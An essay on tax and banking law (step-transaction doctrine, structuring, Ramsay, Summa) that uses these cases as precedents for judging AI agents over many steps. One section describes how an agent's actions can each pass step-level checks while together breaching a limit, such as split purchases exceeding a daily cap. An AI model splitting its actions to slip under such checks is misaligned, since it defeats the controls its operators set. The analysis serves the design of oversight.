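# Step-transaction doctrine and anti-structuring law as precedents for judging what AI agents do over many steps

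## Acts that each obey a rule while the sequence defeats it

The step-transaction doctrine in United States tax law lets judges treat formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes when the steps belong together. The law against structuring, a part of banking regulation, makes it a crime to arrange cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. The doctrine grew out of tax cases of the 1930s and the crime out of a 1986 money-laundering statute, but both address the problem that a person can often avoid a rule by dividing one act into several.

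Suppose a woman has $18,000 in cash to deposit. US banks must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury for cash transactions of more than $10,000. If she deposits the whole sum at once, the bank files a report. If she deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, neither deposit requires one, but she still ends up with $18,000 in the same account.

The other case comes from tax, where a taxpayer may try to avoid the tax on a direct transaction by reaching the same result in several steps. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes *Kuper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. The same people owned a property company and a car dealership. They put all their shares in the property company into the dealership, and the dealership paid cash into the property company the same day. The next day, the dealership gave the property company's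 shares to one of the owners in return for that owner's one-third stake in the dealership. Each step alone looked like an ordinary dealing between a company and its shareholders. By the end of the second day, however, the owners had swapped shares with one another, which would have been taxable if done directly.

### Why rules attach to single acts

Lawmakers write many rules about single acts because single acts are easy to see. A bank teller knows how much cash a customer hands over, but not what the customer did at another bank that morning or plans to do next week. Such rules also let people plan. A depositor can tell beforehand whether a deposit will trigger a report, and a company can work out the tax on a sale before it signs the contract.

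Both advantages help anyone who wants to get around the rule. The actor still chooses how many acts to perform, and each further act may take almost no effort, such as another walk to the bank or another set of signatures.

The temptation is clearest when a rule has a threshold, the figure at which it begins to apply. People choose that figure. Nothing about cash itself changes at $10,000, and American politicians are now arguing over whether to change the threshold. A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). At $30,000, the woman with $18,000 would have no reason to make two trips. The following June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that the Treasury's proposed new rules kept the $10,000 threshold. PYMNTS's *Treasury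 Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that by September the Treasury was considering an increase, and also whether to take into account how long a bank has known its customer.

Splitting an act to stay under a line is not in itself unlawful. Tax avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that less tax falls due, whereas tax evasion means unlawfully escaping tax already due, typically by hiding income or lying about it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) gives an old example of avoidance. The Stamp Act of 1862 put a two-cent duty on any bank check for $20 or more. Someone who owed $20 could write two $10 checks and pay no duty, and the Court held in 1873 that this was no fraud and that the payer "has the legal right to split up his evidences of payment".

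*Ratzlaf* also gives a modern example, which is harder to reconcile with the law on cash. At that time a person could give someone $10,000 a year without having to report a taxable gift, so countless people gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day. This lawfully avoided the reporting duty. Splitting a cash deposit between a Monday and a Tuesday to avoid a different reporting duty is a felony, even though the conduct has the same form, because Congress passed a statute against splitting deposits but not against splitting gifts.

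That statute also uses the word "evading" more broadly than usual. The depositor may owe no tax and is evading a report that the bank, not the depositor, would have had to file.

### Adding up, joining and punishing

A legal system can respond to a split act by adding up the parts, treating them as one act, or punishing the splitting. These responses apply under different conditions and have very different consequences.

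Adding up is the mildest of them. Under an aggregation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and if they come to more than $10,000, in or out, during one business day. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so $9,000 on a Saturday and $9,000 on the Monday make $18,000. The customer's reasons are irrelevant. All that follows is a duty to file, and the duty is the bank's. There is no general prohibition on handling large amounts of cash, as FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* assures the public. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that receives the reports.)

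The rule's limits are also easy to find. It covers one day and depends on what one bank knows, so it doesn't apply to someone who waits until the next day or goes to a second bank.

In tax cases, courts respond by treating the steps as one act, which changes what the taxpayer owes. In *Kuper*, the court looked past the two companies and taxed the owners on an exchange of shares. No one had committed a crime, and the steps remained valid under company law, but they did not produce the tax result the owners had arranged them to achieve.

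Judges sometimes refuse to join steps when the tax authority asks. The picture of a journey from A to D by way of B and C comes from *Smith v. Commissioner* (1982), in which the US Tax Court wrote that "courts are not bound by the twisted path taken by the taxpayer" but declined to join the steps in the case. The taxpayers had traded silver futures, contracts for delivery at a later date, in offsetting positions, so a loss on one side came with a roughly equal gain on the other. They closed the losing side in 1973 and left the gain for the next year. The tax authority wanted the loss and the gain taken together. But prices for different delivery months did not move exactly in parallel, so the later gain was probable but not certain. The judges asked "How nearly parallel is too nearly parallel?" and could not see where they would stop if they joined positions merely because they tended to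 move together.

The judges rejected the taxpayers' contract prices, which bore little relation to the market, and calculated the loss on each trading account as $5,754 instead of the $95,424 claimed. This corrected the figures in particular steps. A court can sometimes deal with much of an abuse this way, without deciding whether the steps form a whole.

Structuring, or splitting transactions to evade a reporting requirement, can bring up to five years in prison under the penalty clause in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The maximum rises to ten years if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence depends on the purpose of the splitting. In one example from FinCEN's notice, a wood-carver who needs $18,000 in cash for supplies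 cashes a $9,000 check on each of two successive days to avoid the report. She commits the offence even though the money is for ordinary business.

The offence also does not depend on whether the bank would have had to add the deposits together. FinCEN's *Suspicious activity reporting structuring* explains that deposits on different business days do not have to be aggregated but can still be structuring. For the woman with $18,000, whether the bank must report therefore does not determine whether she has committed a crime.

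| Two deposits of $9,000 at one bank | Must the bank file a report? | Has she structured? |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Monday, with no thought of the report | Yes, if it knows both are hers | No |
| Both on Monday, to escape the report | Yes, if it knows both are hers | Yes |
| Monday and Tuesday, with no thought of the report | No | No |
| Monday and Tuesday, to escape the report | No | Yes |

The cases in the last two rows look identical to the bank. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that a council of US bank regulators publishes for bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. According to the appendix, bank staff should consider the account's history and what else they know about the customer before concluding that this is structuring.

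### The same problem for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as using software or making purchases, over many steps. Its trajectory is the complete, ordered record of those actions. People who want to keep an agent within limits can use a step-level check, which tests one action using only what is visible at that step, or a trajectory-level check, which tests the history of actions as a whole.

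Step-level checks have much the same advantages as rules about single deposits. They can inspect an action and stop it before it happens, and a developer can know in advance what will pass. They also have the same weakness. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, argue that almost all the controls companies now place around agents are of this kind: classifiers that screen one input or output, rules for one turn of a conversation, and evaluators for one segment of a run. Their simplest example is an agent that buys office supplies and may spend no more than $100 on one purchase without approval and no more than $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the second. A better check on individual purchases would not catch this, because no single purchase shows the total.

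Evasion can be harder to detect in an agent than in a bank depositor. A person who deposits $9,000 in cash on two successive days has done something slightly odd, which is itself evidence. An agent divides nearly every task into small actions, so forty of them in its trajectory are very little evidence of whether anyone was trying to stay under a limit.

The literature offers limited support for comparing the two fields. In a single sentence, Kurady and colleagues call the rules on structuring a regulatory precedent for their purchasing example, because the prohibited behaviour lies in a sequence of related transactions. The fit is looser than that suggests. Their agent breaks its daily limit regardless of anyone's intent, and they expressly exclude the case of an adversary who splits a task on purpose. Structuring requires such a purpose, but it does not strictly require a sequence, since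 the definition in the federal regulations, quoted in the FFIEC manual, covers "one or more transactions". The rule that requires banks to add up a day's deposits is a closer precedent for a daily spending limit.

Their paper argues from invented examples, mostly about insurance, and contains no measurements. It does not discuss the tax cases. Using the step-transaction doctrine as a guide to judging agents is therefore an inference from decisions about taxpayers, and it is justified only to the extent that the two problems are alike.

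### Four views of a sequence

US courts have developed several doctrines against tax-motivated transactions since the Supreme Court decided *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935. *Rethinking the Role of the Judicial Step Transaction Principle* (Keinan, 2007) lists substance over form, step transaction, business purpose, sham transaction and economic substance. These doctrines overlap considerably. They, the anti-structuring law on cash, and the resistance to all of them yield four views of how to judge a sequence of acts.

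On the most permissive view, each step is judged by its own legal form, so someone who obeyed the rule at every step has obeyed it, and a legislature that dislikes the outcome can rewrite the rule. The step-transaction doctrine instead treats linked steps as one transaction. To decide whether steps are linked, judges look for a binding commitment, steps that would be fruitless without one another, or a plan aimed from the start at one result. The economic substance doctrine, now in section 7701(o) of the US tax code, requires the plan as a whole to have a real economic effect and a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The structuring statute treats splitting to avoid a report as the offence itself, so a court need not decide whether two deposits of $9,000 were really one deposit of $18,000.

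## The view that each step stands on its own legal form

Under the most permissive of the four views, a judge applies the rule to the legal rights each step created, even if someone planned the steps together to save tax.

The best-known statement of this view is the House of Lords' decision in the English case *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935, usually cited as 1936). The Duke had signed deeds promising weekly sums to people who worked for him. When computing his surtax, an extra tax on large incomes, he could deduct annual payments he owed under a deed but not wages.

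The judges used a gardener, Frank Allman, as their example. His deed of August 1930 recognised more than 27 years of past service and gave him 38 shillings a week for seven years, ending early if he or the Duke died. He could collect the money whether or not he did any more work. He could still claim full wages for future work, but the Duke's solicitors wrote that they expected him to be content with the 38 shillings plus enough to bring him up to his old pay. One judge assumed that his old wage was 60 shillings, in which case Allman still received 60 shillings, 38 of them under the deed.

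The tax commissioners held that the 38 shillings were wages "in substance", but four of the five judges disagreed. Nobody had suggested the deed was a pretence, and Allman could have quit the next week and kept receiving the money. Lord Macmillan doubted many employers would take that risk. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax, and that a doctrine of substance would replace the law with "the incertain and crooked cord of discretion".

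Lord Atkin dissented, but he did not dispute the Duke's right to arrange his affairs. He read the solicitors' letter as a contract in which Allman agreed to take the 38 shillings as part of his wages. One employee, Detmar Blow, seems to have received no such letter, and Lord Atkin sided with the Duke on Blow's payments. All five judges therefore asked what rights the documents had created, and they disagreed about whether the letter had changed those rights.

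Even the majority allowed judges to disregard a sham, a document that nobody means to act on and that only conceals a different transaction.

### Choice, certainty and the legislature's job

Tax law lets people make many choices for tax reasons alone, such as which kind of company to form or which kind of retirement account to open. Someone who takes the cheaper of two lawful routes has broken no rule, and a judge who wants to tax them as if they had taken the more expensive one has to explain why that route reflects what they really did.

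Taxpayers can also choose when to make a transaction. In *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered a savings institution whose old home loans had lost value as interest rates rose. An owner usually cannot deduct a fall in an asset's value until disposing of it. On the last day of 1980, Cottage Savings exchanged interests in 252 mortgages for interests in 305 mortgages held by four other lenders. Each package was worth about $4.5 million, but the interests Cottage Savings gave up had a face value of about $6.9 million, and it deducted a loss of $2,447,091. Its regulator had allowed lenders to swap "substantially identical" mortgages without recording a loss in their regulatory accounts.

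The Court allowed the deduction. Different borrowers owed the new loans and different houses secured them, so Cottage Savings had exchanged one set of legal rights for another. Its wish for a deduction did not matter. The loss was real, and the swap only determined the year in which Cottage Savings could deduct it.

The argument from certainty is that people must act before any judge reviews what they did, so they need rules they can apply in advance. In the Duke's case, Lord Russell insisted that a person owes tax only under the plain words of a statute, never by inference or analogy. He accepted that someone who falls within those words must pay, however unfair the result. In return, taxpayers can work out what they owe by reading the statute, which is much easier than predicting how a judge will interpret a series of steps.

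If a statute's wording fails to cover a transaction it should have covered, holders of this view leave it to the legislature to fix. Legislators can change the rule for everyone, usually from a stated date, whereas a judge who closes the gap does so for one taxpayer who has already acted.

### How English judges came to read the steps together

In *Ramsay*, the House of Lords (1981) considered a scheme in which each step was genuine, but together the steps achieved nothing except a tax loss. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made plan from a specialist firm to produce a loss of about the same size.

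Ramsay bought the shares of another company, Caithmead, for £185,034. On 23 February 1973 it made Caithmead two loans of £218,750 each, both at 11% interest. The terms let Ramsay lower the rate on one loan, once only, and raise the rate on the other to match. A week later it cut the rate on the first loan to zero and raised the rate on the second to 22%. This made the second loan worth much more, and Ramsay sold it the same day for £391,481, a gain of £172,731 that it hoped was exempt from tax. The change also reduced the value of Caithmead's shares, which Ramsay sold for £9,387, producing a loss of £175,647 to set against its original gain of £187,977. The loss on the shares exceeded the gain on the loan by only £2,916, and a finance house had lent the money on terms that guaranteed repayment.

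Ramsay had an exempt gain and a deductible loss if each step was judged alone, but the judges refused to judge the steps that way. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a court cannot go behind a genuine document, but denied that it must look at one "in blinkers, isolated from any context to which it properly belongs". No contract obliged Ramsay to finish the scheme, but everyone expected it to, and in practice nothing was likely to stop it. The scheme as a whole had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

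Ramsay's lawyers had argued that Parliament should close gaps in tax law. Lord Wilberforce replied that avoidance techniques kept improving and that judges were not obliged to stand still. If they did, other taxpayers would bear the cost, or Parliament would have to spend its time repeatedly amending the law.

Some judges then tried to confine *Ramsay* to schemes whose steps cancelled each other out. This limit was tested in the case of the Dawsons, a father and two sons who had agreed a price with a company called Wood Bastow for their two clothing businesses. If they had sold directly, they would have owed tax on the gain immediately. Owners could defer this tax by exchanging their shares for shares in another company, so the Dawsons exchanged theirs for shares in Greenjacket, a new Isle of Man company, which then sold the businesses to Wood Bastow for cash. These steps did not cancel out,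 because Greenjacket kept the money and the Dawsons owned Greenjacket.

The House of Lords' *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984) nevertheless taxed the family as if they had sold directly to Wood Bastow. Lord Brightman, whose words *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson* preserves, required two findings:

- There must be a pre-ordained series of transactions, which may or may not serve a legitimate business end.
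- Somebody must have inserted steps with no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax.

A court that makes both findings disregards the inserted steps and applies the statute to the end result. Lord Brightman stressed that the second finding concerns business purpose, not business effect, so Greenjacket's lasting existence did not help the Dawsons.

Lord Scarman went further and contradicted the argument about the legislature. He thought that setting the limits of acceptable avoidance was beyond "the blunt instrument of legislation" and that judges would have to do it case by case. Lord Roskill hoped the decision would finally end the influence of the Duke of Westminster's case.

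In *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen)* (1989), owners had exchanged their shares while talks with the eventual buyer were still going on. A majority of the judges, with two dissenting, held that steps can be treated as one transaction only if the series is already pre-ordained when the taxpayer takes the intermediate step. The rule therefore does not cover an owner who prepares for a sale that may never happen.

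### From a rule about schemes to a way of reading statutes

Later judges changed the basis of the rule. In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004), a Barclays leasing company had bought a gas pipeline under the Irish Sea for about £91 million, leased it straight back to the seller, and claimed the tax allowance for spending on equipment. The statute required a trader to have spent money on equipment for its trade and to own the equipment as a result. The company had met both conditions, so the House of Lords granted the allowance regardless of what the seller did with the money.

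Judges now read a provision in the light of its purpose to decide what kind of transaction it is meant to cover, then ask whether the actual transaction, viewed realistically, is of that kind. Addleshaw Goddard's *RBC* (2025), a law firm's commentary, traces the short form of this test to a Hong Kong judgment of 2003. Judges can still treat a planned series of steps as one transaction, but only if the provision applies to the overall result.

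Two recent cases show how much the outcome depends on the statutory provision. Timothy Watts bought government securities for £1.5 million with borrowed money. His own trust paid him about £1.34 million for an option to buy them, then sold the option to a bank for slightly more. The bank paid Watts another £150,400 to exercise it. He counted only that last payment as the price and claimed a loss of about £1.35 million. In *Timothy Watts v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the Court of Appeal counted the bank's payments to both the trust and Watts, because Parliament had meant to relieve real losses and he had not suffered the one he claimed.

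The UK Supreme Court decided *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v HFFX LLP* (2026) on legal form in June 2026. A currency-trading partnership allotted part of its profits to a corporate member, which invested the money and passed the proceeds to individual traders over three years. The traders received letters with the amounts they could expect, but the corporate member could depart from those figures and occasionally did. The tax authority, HMRC, wanted to tax the traders on the expected amounts as their shares of the profit. The judges unanimously refused, because the provision taxed a partner only on profits to which the partner had a contractual right in that period. Even a reliable expectation was not a right, as was also true of the solicitors' letter to Allman. The traders still owed tax under another provision when the money reached them.

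These cases leave more room for legal form than *Furniss* seemed to. They also support the complaint about certainty. In *Royal Bank of Canada* (2025), a Canadian company had paid for work on a North Sea oil field and taken the oil, while its UK subsidiary held the licence. The Supreme Court had to decide whether payments from a later sale of the Canadian company's interest fell under a tax treaty's rule on rights to work natural resources. The majority relied on the subsidiary holding the licence. Lord Briggs, the only dissenter, looked at who had borne the economic benefits and risks. Addleshaw Goddard concluded that the judgment had left the law unclear, more than forty years after *Ramsay*.

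### The Benenson family's retirement accounts

The American case that best supports this view is *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (6th Cir. 2017), a federal appeals court decision about two tax breaks that Congress had created separately.

A domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, exists to reduce the tax on exports. An exporter pays the DISC a "commission" of up to 4% of gross export receipts or half of net export income, even if the DISC does no work for it. The exporter deducts the payment, and the DISC pays no tax on commissions of up to $10 million. A Roth account is a retirement account that holds income savers have already paid tax on. They later withdraw both the savings and the growth tax-free. In 2008 a person could contribute at most $5,000, and a single person earning more than $116,000 could contribute nothing.

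The Benenson family controlled Summa Holdings, the parent of a group of manufacturers. In 2001 two sons each opened a Roth account with $3,500, and each account paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC called JC Export. The family then placed another company, JC Holding, between the accounts and the DISC. Summa paid commissions to JC Export, which passed them to JC Holding as a dividend. JC Holding paid tax at 33% and distributed the rest to the accounts. Between 2002 and 2008 the accounts received $5,182,314, including $1,477,028 in 2008. By then each account held over $3 million. Both sons earned more than $500,000 that year, so neither could have contributed to his account directly.

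In 2012 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recast the 2008 commissions as dividends from Summa to its main shareholders, the sons' father and a family trust, followed by contributions of $1,119,503 to each Roth account. These contributions add up to more than the accounts received, apparently because the IRS counted the money before JC Holding's tax, which the IRS refunded. The IRS also denied Summa's deduction, charged a 6% excise tax on the contributions, and imposed a $56,182 penalty on Summa. The Tax Court struck out the penalty but upheld the recasting.

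The appeals judges reversed. Both sides agreed that every payment complied with the tax code. Judge Sutton accepted that courts may look past a label that misdescribes what happened, such as calling a payment a loan when nobody has to repay it. He borrowed a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. A person who calls a dog a cow to collect a cow subsidy has no claim to it, but rich people who buy real cows for the subsidy do qualify. The Benensons were like the second group, because their payments were what they claimed to be. Congress had made DISCs "all form and no substance", so the agency could not object that this one lacked substance.

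The agency's version of events was also no more accurate than the taxpayers'. In both versions, money left Summa and then entered the Roth accounts in two steps. The agency preferred its own version because it produced more tax. Judge Sutton said he knew of no case in which the agency had used this power to lower someone's tax bill, and he doubted that a power used only to raise taxes could be based on the purposes of the code. English practice is less one-sided. RPC's *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* describes taxpayers who persuaded a tribunal to treat a circular scheme as a whole and so were not taxed on supposed licence fees.

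The agency's main argument was that Congress had never intended the combined benefit. Judge Sutton acknowledged that this might be true and that the result might be poor policy. If Congress saw a loophole, he wrote, "it should fix the problem". The appeals courts that heard other family members' related cases also ruled for the family in 2018.

*Summa* supports the view less than its rhetoric suggests. The judges kept the older doctrine for transactions that misrepresent economic reality, and admitted that the line can be hard to find. The provisions in the case were also unusual, because DISCs and Roth accounts both exist to save tax and most provisions do not. Judge Sutton quoted Learned Hand's remark that nobody has a patriotic duty to pay more tax, but that remark comes from the appeals court opinion in *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the taxpayer lost.

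### When every step is genuine and the series defeats the rule

*Ramsay* is a hard case for anyone who would judge each step alone. The exception for shams does not apply, because the tax commissioners accepted that every transaction was exactly what it purported to be. Yet the consultants' own letter called the plan a pure tax avoidance scheme with no commercial justification. If the loss is allowed, a company with a large gain can avoid the tax on it by paying for such a scheme.

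The arguments for the view are also weakest in Ramsay. The Duke took the risk that his gardener would leave and keep the 38 shillings. Cottage Savings had suffered a real loss and ended up with loans to different people. Ramsay took almost no risk and was back where it started within weeks, apart from its costs. A judge who looks only at the rights each step created cannot weigh that difference, since Ramsay's steps created rights too. The need to plan ahead also counts for less when a scheme's only purpose is to avoid tax, as Ramsay's side admitted was the case.

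Holders of the view reply that the tax in *Ramsay* was badly drafted and that the remedy is to draft it better. The record gives them some support. Lord Roskill mentioned in *Furniss* that a statute had since nullified the Duke's arrangement, and by the time *Ramsay* reached the Lords, Parliament had passed rules against shifting value between assets to create a loss.

The history in *Summa* is less encouraging. Exporters had avoided tax by giving DISC shares to pension plans and other tax-exempt bodies, until Congress stopped this in 1989 by taxing the dividends those bodies received. DISC dividends paid to a traditional retirement account were then taxed twice, first when the account received them and again when the saver withdrew the money. Eight years later Congress created the Roth account, with tax-free withdrawals, and told the agency to treat it like a traditional one unless the code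 provided otherwise. The 1989 fix had been adequate for the accounts that existed at the time, but DISC dividends paid to a Roth account were taxed only once.

A better-drafted rule can cover a series of steps, as do the bank's duty to add up a day's cash and the purchasing agent's $250 daily limit. A person who judges conduct strictly by legal form can enforce both rules, provided they were written beforehand. This reply seems stronger for AI agents than for taxpayers, because a company can change its own agent's limits in an afternoon, while Parliament may need years to amend a tax. But the company still has to foresee which totals will matter. Ramsay's advisers did not have this difficulty, because they had a ready-made scheme and needed the customer to tell them only the size of the gain.

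## The view that linked steps are one transaction: the three tests

Under the step-transaction doctrine, a judge looks back at what the parties did, decides which steps belonged together, and applies the tax rule to the combined transaction. Nobody has to foresee which combinations of steps will defeat the rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark et ux* (1989) contains a standard statement of the doctrine. In April 1979, Donald Clark agreed to merge Basin Surveys, which he owned outright, into a subsidiary of the publicly owned NL Industries. He took 300,000 NL shares and $3,250,000 in cash instead of 425,000 shares. He reported the cash as a capital gain, which was then taxed much less than ordinary income. The IRS classed most of it as a dividend, taxable as ordinary income, and demanded another $972,504.74. To accept the IRS's argument, the judges had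 to imagine that Basin had paid Clark the cash separately, before the merger.

The Supreme Court rejected the IRS's attempt to treat the cash payment in isolation. Justice Stevens wrote that courts may not consider "interrelated yet formally distinct steps in an integrated transaction" independently of the whole. Clark would not have received the cash without the merger, and by taking it he accepted a smaller stake in NL, about 0.9% instead of 1.3%. The cash was therefore part of the price of his company.

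Justice Stevens explained how to treat the steps of an integrated transaction, but not how to recognise one. Sometimes that is easy, as in *Court Holding*, a 1945 Supreme Court case that Grossberg (2018) recounts in *Attacking Tax Shelters*. A married couple's company had agreed orally to sell its apartment building to the tenants when its lawyer noticed that the company would owe a large tax on the sale. The company instead transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the same tenants and credited them with the $1,000 they had already paid the company. The Court held that the company had made the sale.

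Most cases are harder, because businesses deal with one another for years and it is rarely obvious where one transaction ends and the next begins. Judges use three tests to decide whether steps form one transaction. The law firm Steptoe cites a federal appeals court's view that the steps need to meet only one.

### A legal duty to take the next step

Under the binding commitment test, which comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a court joins steps only if the parties were legally bound to take the later ones when they took the first. Quimbee's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Gordon* describes how Pacific Telephone moved its business in three north-western states into a new company and began transferring that company's shares to its own shareholders. Pacific transferred about 57% of the shares in 1961. It expected to sell the rest within three years because it needed capital, and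 it did so in 1963.

The shareholders had bought their shares for less than they were worth, and the tax code treated the discount as a dividend unless an exception for dividing a company applied. The exception required Pacific to part with all the new company's shares, or at least with control, which meant 80%. The 1961 distribution alone fell short, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count it as the first part of a larger one. The Court held that a first step must be identifiable as one when the parties take it, and that "there must be a binding commitment to take the later steps". Pacific had planned the later steps but was not obliged to take them. If the Court had counted them, the 1961 tax bill would have depended on steps Pacific might never take.

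Whoever wants the steps joined must therefore prove an obligation, usually a contract. According to an IRS paper quoted in The Tax Adviser, the test fails if there was even one moment in the series when no obligation existed. This makes the test predictable but very easy to escape, since the parties need only leave the obligation out of their documents. Judges in a 1969 case thought the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if they required a commitment every time. Courts now seldom use the test, and mostly for steps that are years apart, as in *Gordon*.

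The binding-commitment test still applies where the IRS has adopted it. An owner who sells shares at a profit and gives the cash to charity owes tax on the profit, but an owner who gives the shares to a charity, which then sells them, does not. Under a 1978 IRS ruling, when a company buys back donated shares, the donor owes the tax only if the charity was legally bound, or could be compelled, to give them up. In *Gerald A. Rauenhorst, et aux. v. Commissioner* (Rutgers), donors transferred shares to charities on November 12, 1993, and the charities sold them a week later. The IRS wanted to tax the donors on gains of $4,722,484, but the Tax Court found that on the date of the gift the charities had no obligation to sell, and it ruled for the donors.

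### Steps that would be fruitless alone

Under the mutual interdependence test, a court joins the steps if, on a reasonable reading of the objective facts, the legal relations that one step created "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series". The test's wording comes from a 1938 essay by Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet.

*American Bantam Car* (1948), one of the early cases, concerned the rule that lets owners put property into a company tax-free in return for its shares, provided those owners hold at least 80% of the company afterwards. In Grossberg's example, George puts in property that cost him $10 and is now worth $100, receives all 100 shares, and sells 40 of them to Isabella for $40 ten days later. If the steps are separate, he owes tax only on the $36 gain from the sale. If they are one transaction, he ends up with 60% of the company, fails the 80% condition, and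 owes tax on the full $90 gain.

In *American Bantam Car*, the Tax Court treated the steps as separate even though, as The Tax Adviser reports, there was a prearranged plan to dispose of the shares that gave control. A plan alone is not enough to link the steps under this test, because putting a business into a company can be worth doing whether or not some of the shares later change hands.

In *Redding*, another case about a company passing a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, judges disagreed about how to apply the test. According to Quimbee's *Redding v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a water company gave its shareholders one right for each share they held. With two rights and $5, a shareholder could buy a share in the company's subsidiary, Shorewood, for less than market value. The Tax Court treated issuing the rights and later the shares as one tax-free distribution. The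 Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in 1980. Shareholders could sell their rights on a market without buying a Shorewood share, so issuing the rights would not have been fruitless without the later step.

The test is easiest to meet when one agreement depends on another. Tax Notes' *Tenth Circuit Applies Step Transaction Doctrine to Liquidation of Subsidiary* (1991) concerns a wholesale grocer that sold a subsidiary and then bought back all of the subsidiary's assets except one grocery store. The two agreements depended on each other by their terms. The appeals court treated the sale as a liquidation, so the grocer could not deduct a loss on it.

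Financial need can link steps as firmly as a contract. Grossberg describes *Security Industrial* (1983), in which an insurance company acquired two rivals through its holding company, which bought each rival with borrowed money, liquidated it, and passed the policies and assets to the insurer. The holding company could not have repaid its bank otherwise. The judges looked for a "reasoned economic justification standing alone" for each step and found none, because buying the rivals made no sense unless the liquidations followed. To defeat the test, a party has to show that each step was worth taking even without the others.

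### A result intended from the start

Under the end result test, a court looks at the parties' intent and joins steps that "were really component parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach a particular result. The standard case is *King Enterprises Inc. v. United States* (1969), decided by the U.S. Court of Claims.

King was one of eleven shareholders in Tenco, which made soluble coffee. Minute Maid, a maker of frozen juice, wanted to buy Tenco, and its directors rejected three proposals before approving a fourth. In September 1959 the shareholders agreed to exchange their Tenco shares for $3,000,000 in cash, $2,550,000 in promissory notes, and Minute Maid shares worth $5,771,926. Minute Maid's board approved a merger with Tenco in December and completed it the following spring.

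The IRS treated the deal as a sale of shares, taxable at once. King argued that the purchase and the merger were one corporate reorganisation. On that view, it owed no immediate tax on the Minute Maid shares and could report the cash and notes as a dividend, much of which a corporate shareholder could deduct. Nothing had bound Minute Maid to merge with Tenco, but the judges held that they could treat the steps as one transaction without such a commitment. No witness had testified that Tenco's shareholders knew of a merger plan. The judges inferred a plan, "something more than inchoate, if something less than announced", from the timing and the sums at stake.

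Later courts have asked for more. The Tax Adviser cites a 2004 decision that required proof that the parties had an agreement or understanding to reach the result. If one person controls everything and could easily change their mind, the Tax Court has looked for a "firm and fixed plan". In *Weikel* (1986), a man formed a company and later exchanged its shares for those of a public company. His steps did not meet the test because the two sides were still negotiating when he formed his company, and he could explain why he formed it.

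A family that controls every company involved is in the opposite position, since it knows that nobody will interfere with the later steps. Grossberg's example is *True* (1999). One of the True family's oil companies bought ranch land and swapped it for oil and gas leases held by a second family company. The land then passed to the family's ranching partnership. Owners can deduct the cost of an oil lease as the oil runs out, but not the cost of land. The second company had already deducted the whole cost of the leases, but after the swap the first company could deduct what it had paid for the land as the cost of the leases. The Trues admitted that they had always meant to put the ranches in the partnership, but argued that they had a business reason for buying through the first company, which had more cash. The judges rejected this argument, holding that a business purpose does not by itself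 keep steps separate. They also saw no business purpose in using oil companies to buy ranch land.

### The McDonald's restaurants

The three tests can be compared on the facts of *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R.* (1982), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Melvin Garb, Harold Stern and Lewis Imerman owned McDonald's franchises in several states and had fallen out with the company, which wanted to acquire all their restaurants. The three men wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so it could use its preferred accounting method. The two sides agreed on a merger in which the men received 361,235 unregistered shares, which they could not sell to the public until McDonald's registered them. McDonald's agreed to include the shares in a registration planned for June 1973, and the men could force a registration if none took place within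 a year.

The merger closed on April 1. In June a negative report about McDonald's sent the share price from $60 to $52, and the company postponed the registration until the autumn. The group then sold almost all its shares for more than $71 each.

The IRS and McDonald's disagreed about what the restaurant assets had cost for tax purposes. If the deal was a purchase, McDonald's could use the price it had paid, $29,029,000, and its subsidiaries could deduct more for depreciation. If it was a tax-free reorganisation, they had to use the former owners' lower cost figures. An exchange of shares is tax-free because the former owners still have an investment in the business, in a different form, so courts required a "continuity of interest". The group would meet that requirement if a court looked only at April, but not if it also counted the October sale.

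McDonald's therefore wanted the steps joined. The IRS wanted them treated separately, which would have cost the 27 subsidiaries $566,403 in tax. The U.S. Tax Court sided with the IRS in *McDonald's of Zion, 432, Ill., Inc. v. Commissioner* (1981). The group had been determined to sell at the first opportunity but had never promised to, and McDonald's did not care whether it sold.

The appeals judges reversed, and Grossberg describes how they applied each test. Under the end result test, they had little doubt that the parties took every step to cash the group out, based on the history of the negotiations and the group's determination to sell even while the price was falling. Under the mutual interdependence test, they concluded that the merger certainly would not have happened without the guarantee that the group could sell its shares.

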